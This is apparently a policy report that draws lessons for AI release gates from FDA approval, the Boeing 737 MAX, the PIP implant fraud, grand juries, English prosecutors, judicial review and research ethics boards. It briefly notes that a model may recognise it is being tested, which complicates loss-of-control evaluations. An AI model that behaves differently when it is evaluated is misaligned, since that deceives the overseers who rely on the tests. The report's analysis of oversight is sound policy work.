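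The institute acknowledged drawbacks to the FDA's process. Only large companies can easily afford it, though this matters less for frontier models, which only large companies can afford to train. The agency also depends on industry for expertise, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. A quicker route lets some devices through because they resemble an approved one. Over several generations, devices approved this way can drift from the original use. An AI company can similarly make each new model look safe by comparing it with the last.

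The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than foundation models. A regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool gives correct diagnoses, but it cannot list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause. For foundation models, the institute suggests looking to how financial regulation handles systemic risk. This is a good objection to certifying a model as safe for every use, but a weaker one to screening only for a few severe dangers, such as help with hacking or pathogens. Many of those dangers would be present in the model before anyone built an application on it.

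*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions that make drug approval work. A molecule stays the same after approval, while users can retrain a model or give it new tools. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can measure it well, but AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers help to expose unapproved drugs, but AI has few equivalents. Even the FDA's follow-up is patchy. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

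They do not rule out approval for AI, and some of their conditions for it now look closer to being met for hacking capabilities, because a few companies build the strongest models and testers can often establish whether an attack worked. Loss of control is much harder to test for than a drug side effect such as liver damage, because testers disagree about what to measure and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

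The slow pace of drug-style review is harder to fix. If every model lasted only as long as GPT-6 Astra, a standard 10-month drug review would take longer than the lifespans of four models in a row, not counting the years of trials before it. A drug-style gate for AI would have to reuse evidence from one model to the next, so it would be important to know what had changed between them.

### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX for the government

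The FAA has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

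The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials evaluating the design and the pilots' training did not know how much the software had changed.

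Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

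Delegation explains only part of this. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the fleet but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and must itself check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical features. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems such as MCAS and may not interfere with these employees' work. The House investigation had cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law found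 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that the company could still punish these employees through their pay or layoff ranking.

AI regulators will probably need similar help, because developers have most of the experts and the best access to the models. The MAX case suggests that a government should decide the riskiest questions itself, and that whoever clears a product must know about every important change since the tests. Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to copy. Engineers have decades of accidents to learn from, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a given type, whereas they can't withdraw every copy of an open-weight model.

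### PIP's breast implants and its certifier

A private certifier, known as a notified body, has to approve a higher-risk medical device before a company can sell it in the European Union. National authorities license these certifiers, but the manufacturer picks one and pays it. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a badly designed hip implant and found a certifier that was prepared to approve it.

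By then Europe was already dealing with a real scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had an approved design but filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times in about nine years and announced each visit beforehand, so PIP could hide the evidence. TÜV checked PIP's quality system but didn't test the implants or read the business records that would have shown what PIP was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when roughly 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

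TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice gave this defence some support, ruling that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. But a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Even an honest certifier might have missed the fraud, because it was checking a description of the product rather than the product itself.

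New European rules took full effect in 2021. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples, and independent experts review the evidence for some of the riskiest implants. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced.

PIP's trick would in one respect be easier to catch if the product were an AI model. Copies of a model's weights can be compared exactly, so an assessor with access to the developer's servers could confirm that the version on sale is the one it tested. The assessor would also have to check the safeguards and the model's instructions, which a developer can change without changing the weights.

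Harm would be harder to measure after release for AI models than for medical implants. Surgeons know which patients have a particular implant and can count how many implants rupture, but AI-assisted crimes are hard to trace to a model.

Europe's stricter rules also reduced the number of qualified certifiers, and those that remained could not review the existing devices in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of them. A government that suddenly required outside approval for every frontier model would probably face a similar choice between extending its deadlines and accepting quicker reviews.

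## How courts, prosecutors and research boards screen cases

Drug and device regulators decide whether a product is fit to sell, but many legal screening steps decide only whether a case deserves a full hearing. A grand jury that approves a charge does not find anyone guilty, and a judge who lets a claim against the government proceed may still expect it to fail. Research boards are more like a release gate, because the research begins once they approve it.

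| Gate | What it requires | Who supplies the evidence | What follows a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal grand jury | Probable cause to believe that the suspect committed a crime | The prosecutor | A trial, with proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Charging decision, England and Wales | Conviction more likely than not, and a prosecution in the public interest | The police, and the suspect if they wish | A trial, where the court must be sure of guilt |
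| Permission for judicial review, England and Wales | An arguable ground with a realistic prospect of success | The claimant and the public body | A full hearing |
| Research ethics committee, US rules | Risks to participants that are reasonable given the expected benefits | The researchers | The study |
| US federal review of pathogen experiments | Benefits that justify the risks, and no safer method that would work as well | The researchers and their funder | The experiment |

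### Why an early gate can be lenient

Suppose a model that passes one gate goes on to a stricter examination, which catches a share s of dangerous models and clears every safe one. A dangerous model that it catches brings neither benefit nor harm. Letting a model through the first gate then brings, on average,

(1 − p · s) · B − p · (1 − s) · H

which is above zero when

p < B / (s · B + (1 − s) · H)

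If no later examination follows the gate, s is zero and the limit is B/H as before, or 2.5% when the harm is forty times the benefit. If a later examination catches 95% of dangerous models, the limit rises to 34%. A first gate with a 2.5% limit would then mostly reject good cases before anyone had examined them properly.

Lenient screening still has a downside. CREW, a Washington watchdog group, points out that a baseless prosecution can do someone lasting financial, reputational or emotional harm even if a court dismisses the case.

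Unlike a criminal charge, the public release of an AI model is not followed by a trial. The next people to examine the model are its users, and some of them are attackers. A low standard could suit the decision to give a model to a few vetted partners, provided that a separate, stricter decision is required before public release. Using the same low standard for public release would be a mistake, especially for open weights.

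### Grand juries and one-sided evidence

Under the Fifth Amendment, a grand jury must approve charges for serious federal crimes unless the accused waives this right. The former federal judge John E. Jones III describes the process in Salon's *Unprecedented* (2026). Between 16 and 23 citizens meet in secret, with no defence lawyer in the room, and hear evidence that the prosecutor has chosen. At least 12 must agree to indict. The prosecutor is also the grand jury's legal adviser, and in 1992 the Supreme Court refused to make prosecutors show grand jurors evidence that favours the suspect.

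A jury learns little from even accurate evidence if one side picks it. In a hypothetical court where half of all cases are strong, each witness supports the charge 80% of the time in a strong case and 40% of the time in a weak one. If the jury hears one randomly chosen witness support the charge, the chance that the case is strong rises to 67%. If the prosecutor instead interviews five witnesses and presents one who supports the charge, the jury's estimate should rise only to 52%, because almost every strong case has such a witness but so do 92% of weak ones. A reviewer is in the same position when a developer runs five tests and submits the most reassuring result.

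Federal grand juries have very rarely refused to indict. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2010* (2013) recorded 11 suspects whom prosecutors dropped that year because a grand jury would not indict. Roughly 93,000 suspects went to the district courts, which makes about one refusal for every 8,500. A popular version of this statistic uses 162,000 prosecutions, but that total includes about 69,000 matters that magistrates disposed of, and minor offences don't need a grand jury. Even 93,000 is too large a base, since some defendants waive indictment. TRAC, a research centre that collects federal records, counted the matters that prosecutors put to grand juries in 1991 and found 16 refusals in 25,943, or about one in 1,600.

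Prosecutors themselves stopped far more cases than grand juries did. In 2010 they dropped 7,127 suspects because the evidence was weak, about 650 for every one that a grand jury turned away. In 2016 grand juries accounted for six of the 25,486 suspects whom prosecutors declined to pursue, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016* (2020). These tables could miss some grand jury refusals, because a case would count as a prosecution if the prosecutor tried again and got an indictment.

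Grand juries have recently refused several times to indict people whom President Trump regards as enemies. In February 2026 a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video reminding soldiers that they can refuse illegal orders. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) reports that another declined in October to indict Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her 2022 testimony to Congress about Trump. Jones could not recall a grand jury refusing to indict in almost 20 years as a judge.

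Whether refusals have become more common is less clear. CREW counted at least 18 cases in the year and a half to September 2026, or about 12 a year. That is similar to the older official counts, such as the 15 suspects the Bureau of Justice Statistics recorded in 2006. But the official counts should include refusals that never became public, and CREW's probably does not, so the real recent number could be much higher.

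Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a legal alert for defence lawyers, attributes grand juries' recent refusals to indict to weaker screening inside the Justice Department. The department's manual tells prosecutors to bring a case only if the evidence will probably be enough to convict, a much stricter test than probable cause. Grand juries see few weak cases when career prosecutors apply this test, but more when political appointees bypass those prosecutors. This explanation is plausible, but jurors may also have distrusted political cases regardless of the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the hearings are secret.

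Prosecutors can also try again after a grand jury refuses to indict. The Week's *Grand jury rejects charging 6 Democrats for 'orders' video* notes that they could present the lawmakers' case again. If each grand jury had a 30% chance of approving a weak case, at least one of three would approve it 66% of the time. A developer that could take a rejected model to a new assessor would have the same advantage, unless the file included the earlier rejection.

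### What a high pass rate can hide

A high approval rate may mean that a screening body approves almost anything submitted to it, or that it deters prosecutors from submitting weak cases. Suppose prosecutors have 1,000 possible cases, of which 300 are weak. They know the screening body would reject nine in ten weak cases, so they submit only 20 of them, along with the 700 strong ones. The body rejects 18 weak cases and approves the other 702 of the 720 submitted, an approval rate of 97.5%. Screening has still kept out 298 of the 300 weak cases, 280 of them because prosecutors never submitted them.

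A useless gate could have an equally high pass rate if prosecutors dropped the same 280 cases for reasons unrelated to it. Distinguishing a useless gate from a useful one requires finding out why prosecutors dropped the cases, or what happens when the gate changes. Drug companies, too, might abandon some drugs even without a regulator.

Another way to test reviewers is to submit a bad case on purpose, as the reporters with the fake hip implant did. A government could secretly train an AI model to have a dangerous ability, submit it for review, and see whether the reviewer finds the ability.

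The pass rate also doesn't show which cases improved before the decision. If the NSA cleared every model it reviewed for a year, it may have been lax, or developers may have strengthened their safeguards after talking with its testers early on. Outsiders would need the versions from before and after those conversations to tell which.

### Prosecutors who screen their own cases

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, decides whether to bring the more serious charges and then prosecutes them, so in this report's terms it is self-screening. Unlike most AI companies, it applies a standard that an outsider could state as a probability.

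The Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* sets a two-stage test. First, the evidence must offer a "realistic prospect of conviction", meaning that a reasonable court is more likely than not to convict. Prosecutors must consider what the defence will argue, and the suspect can send them material. If the evidence falls short, the case must stop, however serious the crime. If the evidence is sufficient, prosecutors normally then ask whether a prosecution is in the public interest, considering factors such as the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and whether a trial would be proportionate.

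This order prevents a prosecutor from accepting weak evidence because the crime was terrible. An AI company could use the same order to keep a model's commercial promise from influencing how it interprets the test results. But it could not copy the fixed standard of "more likely than not", because the acceptable probability of danger depends on how much harm would follow.

The Code's one exception lets prosecutors charge a suspect on reasonable grounds for suspicion when the case is serious enough to require an immediate decision and there are substantial grounds to object to bail. A government that finds a possible flaw in a model already on sale could also act on weaker evidence, as the United States did with Fable 5, as long as it had to meet the full standard soon afterwards.

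The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) sees only some of the crimes that people report. In the year to March 2025, 6.3% of offences with a victim led to a charge or summons, according to *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Investigators who think the evidence is insufficient may close a case without referring it, even if the charging decision would have belonged to the CPS (*Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition*, 2026). The head of the CPS, Stephen Parkinson, reported that prosecutors charged nearly four in five of the rape cases the police referred last year and that six in ten cases ended in conviction (*Stephen Parkinson, Director of Public Prosecutions, on lessons learned*), but neither figure measures how many good cases the police closed.

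Since 2013 victims have been able to ask for a review of some decisions not to prosecute. A local manager reviews the case first, and a victim who is still dissatisfied can take it to a national unit of specialist lawyers. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Victims' Right to Review Data 2022-2023* lists 1,655 requests and 284 overturned decisions, or about one in six. Victims could have challenged 29,543 decisions that year. If all of those had been wrong at the same rate, prosecutors would have made about 5,000 mistakes. The actual number is probably lower, because victims with a strong case have more reason to ask, though some will have been too exhausted to try. A random check of unchallenged decisions would give a better estimate.

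Once a trial is far enough advanced, prosecutors can stop it only by offering no evidence, which permanently acquits the defendant. Reviews of that decision used to come after the acquittal, so if the reviewer disagreed, the victim could get only an apology. In a pilot, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) began warning rape victims before it offered no evidence, so that they could request a review first. In the pilot's first year, the CPS offered 28 victims a review, 14 asked for one, and two cases continued as a result, according to its *Rape victims to get opportunity for case review before prosecution is stopped*. The scheme went national in July 2026.

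The numbers are tiny, but the same principle favours getting a second opinion on a model before publishing its weights.

### Permission to challenge the government

Anyone who wants an English court to review the legality of a public body's decision needs the court's permission first. According to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), this stage is meant to keep hopeless claims from holding up government and wasting court time. The claimant needs an arguable ground with a realistic prospect of success, but that prospect can be well below an even chance. Senior judges called the threshold "low" in a case cited in *Planning High Court 2025 Session 2* (2025).

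Even so, most claims that reach a permission decision are refused. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) reports that people filed 1,305 applications in the first quarter of 2026, of which 209 had reached the permission stage by the time of the count. Judges had granted permission in 42 and refused it in 123, a success rate of 25% among those decided. This rate excludes the claims still waiting, which were most of the 1,305.

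Grand juries also apply a low standard, but they approve nearly everything. The difference probably lies in who submits the cases. Federal prosecutors have usually dropped their weak cases already, whereas a judicial review claimant may be someone facing deportation, for whom even a poor chance is worth taking. Cost deters some claimants. The Public Law Project (2020) warned that legal aid lawyers may go unpaid if the judge refuses permission, which gives them a reason to turn away doubtful claims, including some that would have succeeded.

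A judge usually decides whether to grant permission on the papers, with a written response from the public body. After a refusal, the claimant has seven days to ask for an oral hearing and must answer the judge's reasons, according to ALBA's *Permission Applications and Responses* (2021). The judge can rule out a hearing by certifying that the claim is totally without merit. When Local Government Lawyer reported the figures for the last quarter of 2025, 170 claims from that quarter had reached the permission stage, and judges had certified 21 of them as totally without merit.

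The public body has no matching right to appeal when a judge grants permission, which is fair because it can still win at the full hearing. A release gate that copied this rule would let developers appeal refusals but let nobody appeal clearances. Suppose reviewers wrongly hold ten safe models and wrongly clear ten dangerous ones. If developers' appeals corrected half of the wrongful holds, five would remain, along with all ten wrongful clearances.

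### Ethics committees and dangerous pathogens

In 1972 the public learned that government doctors had for decades left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study the disease. Two years later the United States passed a law requiring ethics committees for much medical research. Under the current federal rules, a committee must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone from outside the institution. A member with a conflicting interest cannot vote on the study. If the committee rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, and the institution's managers cannot overrule it.

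That last rule gives the committee more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject. But under the rules, the committee is supposed to protect participants and not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings. It could therefore approve a study that is safe for participants even if the published results would explain how to make a weapon.

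Committees also disagree about the same study. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had submitted one low-risk study of medical practice to 43 sites of the US veterans' health service. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Local knowledge might justify some variation, but hardly that much. If several licensed auditors could clear AI models, developers would soon learn which was the most lenient.

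The US health department set up a separate review in December 2017 for experiments that might make a virus more dangerous, after a three-year pause in funding for some of this work. A panel from across the department judged whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would answer the same question. Only three projects had reached the panel by early 2023.

The criteria for review explain much of this. Research qualified only if the department was considering funding it and the funding agency could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Surveillance and vaccine work had exemptions, and privately funded research was not covered. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for review, and Congress's auditors complained in 2023 that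 nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated".

A rule that requires review based on an experiment's expected result cannot catch unexpected results, and researchers do such experiments partly because they don't know what will happen. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that experiments it funded with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not need the panel's review, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. It told the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed.

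Three referrals in five years could mean that very few projects were dangerous, that scientists avoided work that would need review, or that funders referred too few projects. In 2023, the government's advisers recommended broadening the definition to include moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens. A broader policy was due to begin in May 2025, but the day before it was to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

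AI companies face the same temptation when they forecast that a training run will stay below a threshold. The remedy is to test again during the work, and to have someone other than the sponsor check a random sample of the projects that never went to review.

### What a release gate could borrow

The simplest addition is a person whose job is to argue against release. They would need the full list of tests, including those the developer dropped. Otherwise they would be like a grand jury that sees only the evidence the prosecutor presents. Inside a company, they would also need protection from managers who want to launch, as Boeing's employees did. In a government review, the developer should be able to respond to the case against release. In either setting, arguing against release can't make up for a test that nobody ran, and a 30-day review leaves little time for argument.

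Written reasons let other people use the argument behind a decision. A judicial review claimant can respond to a refusal because the judge has explained it. The Crown Prosecution Service is extending a scheme that tells victims directly why prosecutors charged or dropped a case, after a pilot that reached about 34,000 people (*Victims to receive clearer communication on charging decisions*). Reasons for holding back an AI model may describe a weakness that attackers could use, so a reviewer might give the developer the full version and publish a short one.

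Clearances as well as refusals should be open to a second review. Somebody would have to contest clearances on behalf of people who don't yet know that a model could harm them. An outside assessor could have the right to demand a fresh review before an irreversible release, with a limit on the number of demands so that the assessor could not block every model.

Finally, gatekeepers need to record what they screen out. CREW wants courts to give notice when a grand jury refuses to indict and to publish anonymised totals. For AI, a register could list every model that a developer or government held, changed or withdrew during review, and how long each step took. Developers might then avoid recording their early doubts, so the register would have to track models from a fixed point, such as the end of training, and include those that never reached a formal review.
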